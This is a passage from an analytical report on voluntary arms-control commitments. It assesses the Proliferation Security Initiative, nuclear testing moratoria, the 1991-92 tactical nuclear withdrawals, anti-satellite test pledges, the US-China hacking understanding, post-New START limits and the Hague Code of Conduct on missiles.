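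| February 2007 | American equipment for Syria, suitable for testing missile parts | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, used in making rocket propellant | An Asian government sent it back after the ship had diverted to its port |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a flight between Syria and North Korea | A government refused overflight |

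None of the five cases involved boarding a ship at sea. In four of them, the transfer broke a national export law or a UN resolution, so the governments had grounds to act regardless of their commitments under the initiative. Boese concludes in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (2008) that nobody can know whether the governments would have worked together without the initiative. The United States had been stopping such shipments with other countries' help for years before the initiative began in 2003.

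Even a reliable count would mean little without the number of attempts. Eleven interdictions would be impressive if smugglers had tried 20 times in those nine months, but trivial if they had tried 500. A rising count could result from better cooperation, more smuggling or better intelligence.

In the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2007), the maritime policy analyst Mark Valencia tried to gauge what share of trafficking the initiative had stopped. He compared its claimed interdictions with a Stanford University database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and called the result "rather poor". The comparison is loose because several of the known interdictions involved missile parts, and no database can include undetected shipments.

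### Supporters, critics and auditors

The National Institute study, much of it researched and written by former official Susan Koch, makes the favourable case. All the current and former officials interviewed for the study thought the initiative had deterred smugglers, some of whom had given up or cut back. Others had adapted by avoiding the ports of participating states and ships from countries with boarding agreements, and by sending their most sensitive goods by air.

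If this is true, the initiative changed the behaviour of smugglers, who had made no commitment to it, and a detour probably adds time and expense. But a shipment that takes another route still arrives, and aircraft are harder to stop than ships. The officials also had an obvious interest in believing that their work had deterred smugglers.

Valencia accepts that the initiative made governments more alert and probably forced some traffickers to change tactics. He mainly objects to its secrecy and double standards. The United States used the initiative against Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not against India or Pakistan, both of which had built covert networks to buy nuclear goods. In *Interdiction* (2010), Valencia proposes a neutral body, preferably within the UN, to assess the intelligence and decide which cargoes to stop. This would make the choice of targets fairer, but it would probably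 stop fewer ships, since intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share their sources with the body and its members would have to agree while the cargo was moving.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2006 that the Pentagon and the State Department adopt indicators to measure the initiative's results. In November 2008 it found that the agencies still had none, and in 2012 it reported that they needed to do more to measure effectiveness. The US government, which had the best access to the facts, had therefore praised the initiative's success for nine years without working out how to measure it, though this does not show that the initiative failed.

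The public evidence does not support a firm verdict, and the Congressional Research Service reaches none in its review. The Service reports supporters' view that exercises and boarding agreements have created an expectation of cooperation, but it doubts that the published counts prove much. It also observes that officials seem to feel less need than before to credit particular operations to the initiative. The most convincing short judgement is still that of Cirincione and Williams (2005), who in *Putting PSI into Perspective* called the initiative a good programme and a valuable extension of export controls, but one that its promoters had "puffed up out of proportion".

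### China, India and the UN sanctions

China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan had still not joined the initiative in 2018. China borders North Korea, and many of Asia's shipping routes pass the other three. In 2005 a senior Chinese arms control official said his country was staying out because it doubted that interdictions were legal, according to UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005).

The text of the Principles gives the objection little support. *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a chapter in a book on nuclear weapons and international law, concludes that the Principles are compatible with the freedom of the high seas and the need for the flag state's consent. But China had some reason to worry about how the United States would use them. John Bolton, who led the American delegation in the founding talks, had argued that a right to pre-emptive self-defence could justify interdictions.

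Countries outside the initiative have also stopped cargo. In August 2008, India blocked a North Korean plane from delivering cargo to Iran at the request of the United States. In April 2018, Indonesia, which had long opposed the initiative, detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal, after another country told it where the coal was going. Good intelligence and a legal reason to act seem to matter more than joining the initiative.

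The UN Security Council supplied the legal reason to stop North Korean cargo. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, the Council banned trade in ballistic missiles with the country, so a cargo like the *So San*'s would now be illegal. After the second test, in 2009, it called on flag states to let others inspect suspect ships at sea. It did not authorise force, but a flag state that refuses must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection, and other states may not refuel the ship.

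The first prominent test came within weeks. An American destroyer shadowed the *Kang Nam 1*, a North Korean freighter bound for Myanmar, until it returned home. The head of the US Navy credited the UN resolution. Others suspected that Malaysia had blocked the payment for the cargo, or that North Korea had sent the ship as bait to embarrass the Americans. None of these explanations depends on the initiative.

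Later sanctions also required states to deregister ships under North Korean control. This can leave a ship stateless and open to boarding, as the *So San* was. The Council also banned trade with Iran in nuclear and missile goods from 2006. Those measures lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal but later returned, and in December 2025 the initiative's participants pledged to enforce them. In both cases, binding rules outlawed cargo that the initiative could only encourage states to look for. The contacts and procedures that participants had built up may still have helped them enforce those rules.

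### What the exercises are for

The initiative is still active, mainly through meetings and drills. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Pacific Shield 25, the eleventh exercise in a series that Asian and Pacific participants take turns hosting. Forces from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States practised at sea, and Japanese customs officers, coast guards and police rehearsed a port inspection. France hosted another exercise, Golden Isles, the same year, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases*.

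In June 2026, more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo. They studied smugglers' methods, worked through invented cases and discussed what to do with seized cargo, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). Public accounts of these events describe threats and training but no longer include the running totals of successes that officials used to announce.

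A suspect container may be in port for only a few hours, and in that time officials have to find out which law applies, who can order a search and where to store dangerous material. They will be quicker if they have met their foreign counterparts and rehearsed the decision. An unenforceable promise is good enough for this kind of coordination problem.

The initiative is better judged as a way for willing governments to practice cooperating than as a restraint on those who trade in dangerous weapons. Officials from dozens of countries have trained together under it for more than twenty years, at little cost. The public evidence that it has restrained the weapons trade consists of a few disclosed cases and officials' own claims.

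The initiative also depends on its participants continuing to cooperate. Russia endorsed the Principles in 2004 and joined the Operational Experts Group. The Principles' definition of states "of proliferation concern" covers those that receive missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction as well as those that sell them. Russia now buys missiles from North Korea, and these can cross the two countries' land border, where the other participants' boarding agreements and port inspections don't apply.

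## Do voluntary promises to stop an activity hold?

Some voluntary halts have lasted for decades. Halts tend to hold when the states that declare them have little further need of the activity and would soon notice if a rival resumed it. A state gives up more by stopping an activity than by giving notice of a launch or helping with a port search, because it loses something its armed forces or companies could use. The longest-running example is the halt to nuclear testing, which failed on the first attempt.

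### The testing halt of 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests worried the public in many countries. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing as long as the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States and Britain first carried out tests they had already planned. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being.

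None of the three powers tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years, though their promises grew looser. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

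The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began two days later. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. Moscow cited the French tests and the Berlin crisis, but neither the United States nor Britain had tested, so the Soviet Union had broken at least the spirit of Khrushchev's promise. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric ones the following April. In 1962 the two superpowers exploded more than 170 devices, the highest total of any year.

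Nobody could have hidden these explosions, because aircraft could collect the debris, but the Soviet Union did hide its preparations. A large series of tests takes months to organise, and Soviet engineers did much of this work while diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. In the repeated game described earlier, a cheat gains only while its breach stays hidden. The Soviet Union, however, already had a head start when it broke its promise, because the Americans needed months to prepare a comparable series.

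Both sides were also strongly tempted to resume testing, because they were designing new warheads for long-range missiles and had no good substitute for test explosions. Even during the halt, scientists at Los Alamos ran secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

### Testing since the 1990s

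Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 but resumed them after 18 months because the Americans kept testing. He announced another halt in October 1991. The next year, the United States stopped testing without inspections when Congress imposed a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended. France also stopped in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series of six tests despite worldwide protests, and then closed its Pacific test site. China kept testing until July 1996.

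The table gives the date of each state's last test. Most of the dates come from *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control research project. The totals count explosions set off together as one test.

| State | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 715 | 1990 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
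| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |

These halts have some legal backing, so they are not purely voluntary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and 179 states have ratified it, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The treaty has not entered into force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But all three have signed it, and Rusten notes that a signatory has a legal duty not to act against a treaty's purpose. The treaty also gives the moratoria a common definition of a test and a monitoring system.

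The system's seismic stations can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was about thirty times as powerful. A state could try to hide a smaller test, or muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity (known as decoupling). The treaty also forbids tests far below the 500-tonne threshold, because its negotiators agreed to rule out any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. On-site inspectors might settle a dispute over such a small explosion, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

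The United States and Russia have given up fairly little by stopping nuclear tests. They have the data from their earlier tests, and they check their warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Since 1996, the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year that there is no technical or military need to test. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025), a Defense News article, expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up. China, with only 45 tests and a fast-growing arsenal, arguably gives up the most, but Rusten thinks it is very unlikely to test first while the other two hold back.

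The moratorium therefore requires less restraint from the two countries that tested most. It still seems to affect them, because each has tied its restraint to the other's. Russian officials have repeatedly said that their country will not test as long as the United States does not. After President Trump wrote in October 2025 that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", President Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming Russian tests. If either government cared only about its own technical needs, its rival's plans would matter much less to it.

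Trump's energy secretary said within days that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Another senior official, Christopher Yeaw, said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had detected the explosion. The United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests itself, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026).

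Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the monitoring system, confirmed that it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold, and Floyd said the data alone were not enough to determine their cause. China's disarmament ambassador called the accusation "merely a pretext" for the United States to resume testing, according to Newsday. The public evidence does not prove the accusation. If it is true, the moratorium has stopped large tests, from which weapon designers learn the most, but not small ones.

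In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, which 168 states backed. The following August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that "even contemplating" new tests was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). By then the United States had talked about resuming tests for ten months but had not openly done so. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to its nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). Similar American experiments have aroused Russian suspicion before. Rusten proposes placing neutron detectors at the old test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a chain reaction.

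### The nuclear weapons withdrawn in 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives went much further than a halt in testing, because the two sides promised to withdraw and destroy thousands of existing weapons. They mainly covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms meant for use on a battlefield or at sea, such as nuclear artillery shells and depth bombs.

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its arsenal. They prepared a response in about three weeks (Susan Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992*, 2012). On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships and attack submarines. He said the United States would do this whatever Moscow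 did, and invited the Soviets to take similar steps. The two sides never negotiated a text, but Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev answered with comparable pledges on 5 October. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, repeated those pledges and added specific cuts.

The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States removed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992. NTI puts the combined total withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals until then.

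It is much harder to tell how many weapons Russia destroyed. The table compares Russia's pledges with figures that one of its generals, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, gave in 2007.

| Tactical weapons | What Russia pledged | What the general reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Eliminate all warheads | A commitment to remove them completely |
| Air defence | Eliminate half | Cut by 60 percent |
| Navy | Eliminate a third | Cut by 30 percent on nuclear submarines |
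| Air force | Eliminate half | Cut by 50 percent |

On these figures, Russia roughly kept its word everywhere except perhaps in the ground forces, for which the general gave no number. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry had earlier said the country had "practically carried out in full" all the reductions. But in 2003 the head of Russia's missile troops and artillery said these troops still trained to carry out nuclear strikes, and Russia later equipped its ground forces with the Iskander, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by the pledge on ground-based missiles.

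Russia has maintained that the initiatives are not legally binding but remain relevant. In 2018 it said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent and moved the rest to central storage. Outsiders cannot check this, because the initiatives include no inspections and estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 21,700. A 75 percent cut would leave between 3,000 and 5,400 weapons. The Arms Control Association estimated that Russia had about 1,850 in 2017, which would mean a cut of 85 to 91 percent. The presidents also never defined in their speeches what "eliminating" a weapon meant. The American accusation about the ground forces is convincing, but Russia clearly made very large reductions.

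Both sides had their own reasons to make these cuts. American artillery shells in West Germany had been meant to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, which had dissolved in July 1991. Many of the shells would have landed on German soil. The Soviet army wanted its weapons out of republics that were about to become independent. The initiatives therefore changed the two sides' behavior less than the size of the cuts suggests, but Bush's announcement probably affected how fast and how far Moscow went. Gorbachev replied within eight days and closely matched several of the American steps, including the removal of weapons from ships.

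The lack of verification mattered little at first, because neither side needed the other to comply. The United States no longer wanted most of the weapons it gave up, and would have been safe without them even if Russia had kept its own. Speed mattered more, because a treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and thousands of warheads might still have been in Ukraine and Kazakhstan when those countries became independent. This is one of the few cases where a political commitment plausibly reduced danger as well as changing behaviour.

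The pledges were easy to erode, though, because they had no agreed text. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, 18 years after assuring other governments that all of them were on Russian soil. The same year, the US Congress ordered the navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines. Bush's pledge to keep such weapons off submarines had applied only in "normal circumstances", so deploying the missile would not clearly breach it.

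### Anti-satellite missiles

When a missile destroys a satellite, the fragments can threaten other spacecraft for years. A Chinese test in January 2007 left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its old satellites, and the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, had to shelter in their capsules. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that fly directly from Earth to a satellite.

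By the end of 2023, 36 other states had made the same pledge, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. None of the 36 had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. Only the United States, China, India and Russia had done so, and the last three did not join. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution urging others to make the pledge. India abstained. Russia and China voted against it, objecting that the pledge would leave states free to develop and deploy anti-satellite weapons. They preferred a treaty banning weapons in space.

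No state is publicly known to have carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test since the United States pledged in April 2022 not to conduct them. This is weak evidence that the pledge works, because the tests were always rare. China, the United States, India and Russia carried out one each between 2007 and 2021, or about one every four years. At that rate, one would expect 1.2 tests between April 2022 and December 2026. If tests occur at random, there is about a 30 percent chance of seeing none in that period even without a pledge.

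The pledge also required very little change from the United States. The country last destroyed a satellite in 2008, with an interceptor missile launched from a ship, and it still has such interceptors. The pledge allows it to keep testing them against other missiles, or to fire one at an empty point in space. The other 36 states did not have to change anything immediately, though the pledge may discourage one of them from developing such a weapon later.

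A breach of the pledge would be easy to detect, because the United States and several companies track objects in orbit by radar and would notice a new cloud of debris within hours. A state that tests also endangers its own satellites and astronauts, which gives China, India and Russia a reason for restraint even without a pledge. That risk did not stop Russia from testing in 2021, and it does not rule out less conspicuous attacks, such as jamming a satellite or sending a spacecraft to disable it, which the pledge does not cover. The pledge would not cover the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that the United States accused Russia of developing in 2024 either, though a 1967 treaty already prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

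### The US-China understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so each side could still hack the other's ministries and weapons manufacturers for military or political purposes.

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing industrial designs on a huge scale. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The groups were active in more than 60 networks a month in early 2013, but in fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, although some commentators credited the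 agreement.

FireEye suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganising the Chinese military and bringing its hackers under tighter control, partly to stop officers from stealing secrets for private profit. In 2013 another security company, Mandiant, had publicly traced a hacking group to a Chinese army unit, and in May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with theft. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on those who profited from stolen secrets, and by August American newspapers were reporting that he was about to impose them. A senior Chinese official flew to Washington to settle the matter shortly before Xi's visit.

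China therefore seems to have promised something it had already partly begun to do, under threat of sanctions. Von Stein found the same selection effect in the International Monetary Fund's records. The understanding may still have kept intrusions low for a while, because it gave officials in Beijing a reason to restrain hackers and American officials an agreed standard to cite when they complained.

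The fall in break-ins may also have been smaller than it looked. FireEye could count only the break-ins it discovered, largely at companies that used its services. It also warned that the remaining groups had become more selective and harder to detect. CrowdStrike, a rival, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into several American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement.

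By 2018 the promise had failed. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, the United States charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusations. Much of the hacking seemed to have moved from the army to this ministry, whose hackers were more skilled. Relations had also worsened with the start of a trade war, in which the United States cited technology theft as one reason for raising tariffs. Further tariffs were a weaker threat once the first had taken effect.

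Hidden breaches were a much bigger problem here than with nuclear tests or satellites. According to Mandiant, half of the hacked organisations it investigated in 2015 took at least 146 days to find out. To prove a breach of the understanding, investigators then had to identify the hackers, link them to a government and show that the government meant to help a company. A stolen design for a jet engine can help both an air force and an aircraft maker, so China could claim that a theft was ordinary espionage. China also stood to lose a lot by keeping the promise, since it had launched an ambitious plan in 2015 to catch up in aircraft, chips and other advanced industries.

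### Warheads after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, so for the last three years those limits depended partly on a political commitment.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump declined, saying that experts should work on a better treaty. American officials objected that the old limits left out many Russian weapons and all of China's (The Washington Times, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Yeaw said on 17 February that he knew of no such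 agreement (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

The two governments were left with statements that promised very little. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that his country would keep its forces steady for now if the United States did. DiNanno said only that the United States would expand its forces "if directed by the President". In August a source told a Russian newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Meanwhile, the United States was pursuing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

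On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply.

A tacit limit on warheads would be hard to sustain because the United States and Russia both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they do now. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February that Russia could begin a rapid campaign to add warheads to its missiles. Satellites can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. American and Russian inspectors used to check the number of warheads on selected missiles, but they have not visited each other's bases since 2020.

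## Do voluntary codes turn into accepted norms or binding law?

A political commitment can also influence states that never made it. Parts of the voluntary missile rules have spread this way, and the UN Security Council has made one list of controlled goods binding. But there is hardly any sign that the Hague Code's pledge of restraint in building missiles is becoming a norm, in the sense that even states that break it feel they must deny, hide or justify doing so.

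Three signs suggest that a voluntary code has become a norm: states that never joined follow it anyway, violators hide or excuse what they do, and lawmakers adopt it. In 2025, for example, California required large AI developers to publish the kind of safety frameworks that several had already published voluntarily. These signs can mislead, because states outside the code may comply for a reward, violators may be hiding to avoid sanctions, and lawmakers may have acted for reasons unrelated to the code.

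### Why India joined

For years India was a target of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Indian officials called discriminatory. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency for buying Russian rocket engines. India also did not join the Hague Code when it opened in 2002.

In July 2005 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised President Bush that India would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime without being a member, and India formally notified the members of this in 2008. The United States backed Indian membership from 2010. Italy reportedly blocked India's application in 2015 because of a dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. India subscribed to the Hague Code at the start of June 2016 and joined the regime later that month.

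Rewards explain this timing better than a change in India's views does. Singh made his promise as part of the deal that led to India's 2008 exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules. Membership brought another benefit. India and Russia jointly make the BrahMos, a cruise missile that then had a range of just under 300 kilometres. In 2009 Gormley reported that extending this range would require restricted technology from Russia, a member of the regime. Within a year of joining, India tested a BrahMos with a reported range of more than 400 kilometres.

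India also gave up little by its promise, because it had sold hardly any missiles abroad. When it later sold the BrahMos to the Philippines, it reportedly supplied a version with a range of 290 kilometres. India had already received its main rewards by then, so the sale is consistent with a norm, but it is also consistent with India seeing nothing to gain from annoying its new partners. India has been more selective about the Proliferation Security Initiative. By 2018 it had attended exercises as an observer but had not joined, according to the Congressional Research Service.

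Sokov (2019) argues in *The Hague Code of Conduct* that states will resist export controls unless they get something in return, because they see missiles as usable weapons that others want to deny them. India's case supports this view and may also help explain why the Code has trouble attracting the remaining outsiders with large missile programmes. The Code encourages cooperation on peaceful uses of space, but Sokov finds that little has come of it.

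Launch notices look more like a norm, because some states outside the Code give them without any obvious reward. China announced its Pacific test in July 2026. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005, when neither subscribed to the Code, to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. But the practice is older than the Code. India and Pakistan had promised each other such notices in Lahore in 1999. In May 1980, China publicly announced the impact area of a long-range missile test in the Pacific more than a week ahead, far more warning than the United States says it received in 2026.

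### Excuses for late or missing notice

On the day of the 2026 test, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China had notified the relevant countries and complied with international law and practice, according to Xinhua's *Test launch of missile routine arrangement of Chinese navy* (2026). Responding to American complaints three days later, Mao said the notice demonstrated the Chinese military's openness and transparency. She added that the United States launches strategic missiles from submarines every year, according to Global Times' *US' criticism on China's missile test typical example of double standards* (2026). In August, China's disarmament ambassador said neither past practice nor the Code required China to give notice, nonproliferation.eu reports.

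China wanted credit for giving notice but refused to accept a duty to give it. In July its officials argued that they had done what was expected, when they could have said that other countries had no claim to notice. Governments therefore seem to expect some warning from one another before a long-range test over the open ocean, though they disagree about how much.

North Korea usually gives no notice of its missile tests. In October 2022, after the UN's civil aviation body condemned its launches, the North Korean aviation authority called them self-defence against American threats and insisted that they had not endangered aircraft. North Korea has often warned shipping authorities or the Japanese coast guard before launching satellites, which it presents as a peaceful activity. Even North Korea, then, seems to accept that other countries have a legitimate interest in safety. However, this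 is weak evidence of the Code's influence, because long-standing shipping and aviation rules reflect the same interest.

The Hague Code of Conduct's pledge of "maximum possible restraint" on ballistic missiles does not seem to have become a norm. If it had, governments would probably show some embarrassment about expanding their arsenals. But no government acts as though it needs an excuse for owning such missiles, and countries inside and outside the Code parade them through their capitals and publish films of their tests.

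Governments are less open about selling missiles. Fear of American sanctions is one reason for denials such as Russia's over Iran, but it does not explain why North Korea gave an excuse for its sales, since it had almost no American trade to lose. In 1998 North Korea openly admitted to exporting missiles, said that it needed the foreign currency, and offered to stop in return for compensation. The excuse is modest evidence of a norm against missile sales, though North Korea was also using it to start bargaining over compensation.

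### What became law

In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to control the export and transport of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that can deliver them, and related materials. The Hague Code had opened 17 months earlier, and President Bush had proposed the Proliferation Security Initiative 11 months earlier. The dates alone do not establish that these voluntary initiatives grew into law.

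The drafting history of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 suggests that it did not turn the Proliferation Security Initiative into binding law. Early American drafts called on states to interdict shipments if necessary, which is the initiative's central idea. China objected, and the Council settled for a call to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", according to the Congressional Research Service. The final text does not mention the initiative and gives states no new power to stop ships.

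The Hague Code influenced the resolution even less. The resolution does not require states to announce launches, and its definition of delivery systems includes unmanned systems other than ballistic missiles, while the Code covers only ballistic missiles. The requirement for national export controls draws more on the older supplier groups, but the Council asked states to draw up their own control lists where necessary rather than imposing those groups' lists on everyone.

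The initiative and the resolution probably had a common cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists would obtain such weapons, and it pushed for new controls in several forums at once. The exposure of A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in early 2004 made the case more urgent. Resolution 1540 then helped the voluntary initiative, because the State Department could tell hesitant governments that joining was a way to meet their obligations under the resolution.

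The link to maritime law is closer but still uncertain. In October 2005 governments adopted a protocol to the convention on unlawful acts at sea. Its parties must make it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction and certain related goods by ship. The protocol also sets out how one party can ask another for permission to board a ship flying the other's flag. The Congressional Research Service describes this procedure as similar to the boarding agreements the United States had begun signing under the initiative in 2004.

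The similarity does not prove that the protocol came from the initiative. Governments began revising the convention after the 2001 attacks, before the initiative existed, and the United States had modelled its boarding agreements on earlier ones against drug smuggling. The protocol is also weaker in one respect than the American agreements that treat a flag state's silence as consent. Those agreements presume consent after two hours, while the protocol does so after four, and only if the flag state has chosen this option in advance. The initiative may have helped the negotiations, but the protocol would probably have existed without it.

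The clearest case of a voluntary rule becoming law is the Missile Technology Control Regime's list of controlled goods, because the Security Council adopted the text of the list itself. On 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council banned the supply of missile goods to the country and defined those goods using a document that reproduced the list. In December it used the same document for Iran.

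The nuclear test created the political will to act, but the Council could hardly have written about 80 pages of technical definitions in five days. It used the voluntary regime's list, which members had spent 19 years refining. But the Council made the list binding only for trade with two countries it wanted to punish. Trade with everyone else remained subject to national law and the members' political commitment.

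### What the UN votes show

Every two years the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the Hague Code. In 2020, 176 states voted in favour, according to Maitre and Héau. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* lists 172 votes in favour, 2 against and 10 abstentions in December 2024. The drop of four votes probably means little. Only 167 states had voted in favour in committee a few weeks earlier, so attendance alone can change the total by that much.

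The Code had 145 subscribers in 2024, so at least 27 of the states that voted for it had not joined. Their votes are weak evidence that support is spreading beyond the membership. Subscribing is free, and a country without missiles has almost nothing to report, so a government that votes for the Code but does not subscribe is not showing much commitment.

The vote was also one of nearly 200 recorded votes the Assembly held that day, when it adopted 72 texts on disarmament and security, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Another text, a decision called "Missiles", passed by 163 votes to 6. Iran, a long-standing opponent of the Code, had first proposed the agenda item for that decision in the 1990s. With 193 member states, at least 142 must have voted for both the decision and the text on the Code. Many delegations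 evidently support almost any moderate text on missiles.

The lopsided result shows that few governments want to oppose the Code in public, which gives diplomats something to cite when they criticise an unannounced test. But the result is poor evidence of what governments without missiles would do if they had some to test.

### A first step without a second

The Code's founders meant it to lead to stricter rules. Maitre and Héau write that later proposals included further confidence-building measures and regional arrangements, but that these hopes "have not been fulfilled". The UN convened three panels of government experts on missiles between 2001 and 2008. The second could not agree on a report, and none of the three led to a treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join their ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. No other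 country joined, and the ban collapsed in 2019.

The Code may even have replaced a more ambitious agreement. In 1999 Russia proposed a Global Control System for missiles, which Sokov compares in scope to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He describes the Code as partly a reaction to that plan. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states sometimes use a non-binding text to head off a binding one, and that might apply here. But a missile treaty had poor prospects anyway, and without the Code the most likely outcome was no worldwide agreement.

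Missiles have since become harder to restrict, because more armies use them with conventional warheads. Sokov points out that suppliers feel less need to hold back when a buyer's missiles are not connected to a nuclear programme. The founders had based their case for restraint on that connection.

### Did leaving out cruise missiles make them acceptable?

Gormley argues that leaving cruise missiles out of the Hague Code did harm, because a worldwide code for ballistic missiles alone gave the impression that the spread of cruise missiles mattered less. From 2004, land-attack cruise missiles spread quickly in the Middle East, South Asia and North-East Asia.

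One of Gormley's main examples is the American deal that allowed South Korea longer ranges for cruise missiles than for ballistic missiles. South Korea acted as if the deal set no range limit on cruise missiles, and announced its new types after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Gormley notes the irony that the United States wanted to prevent a ballistic missile race but fuelled a cruise missile race instead.

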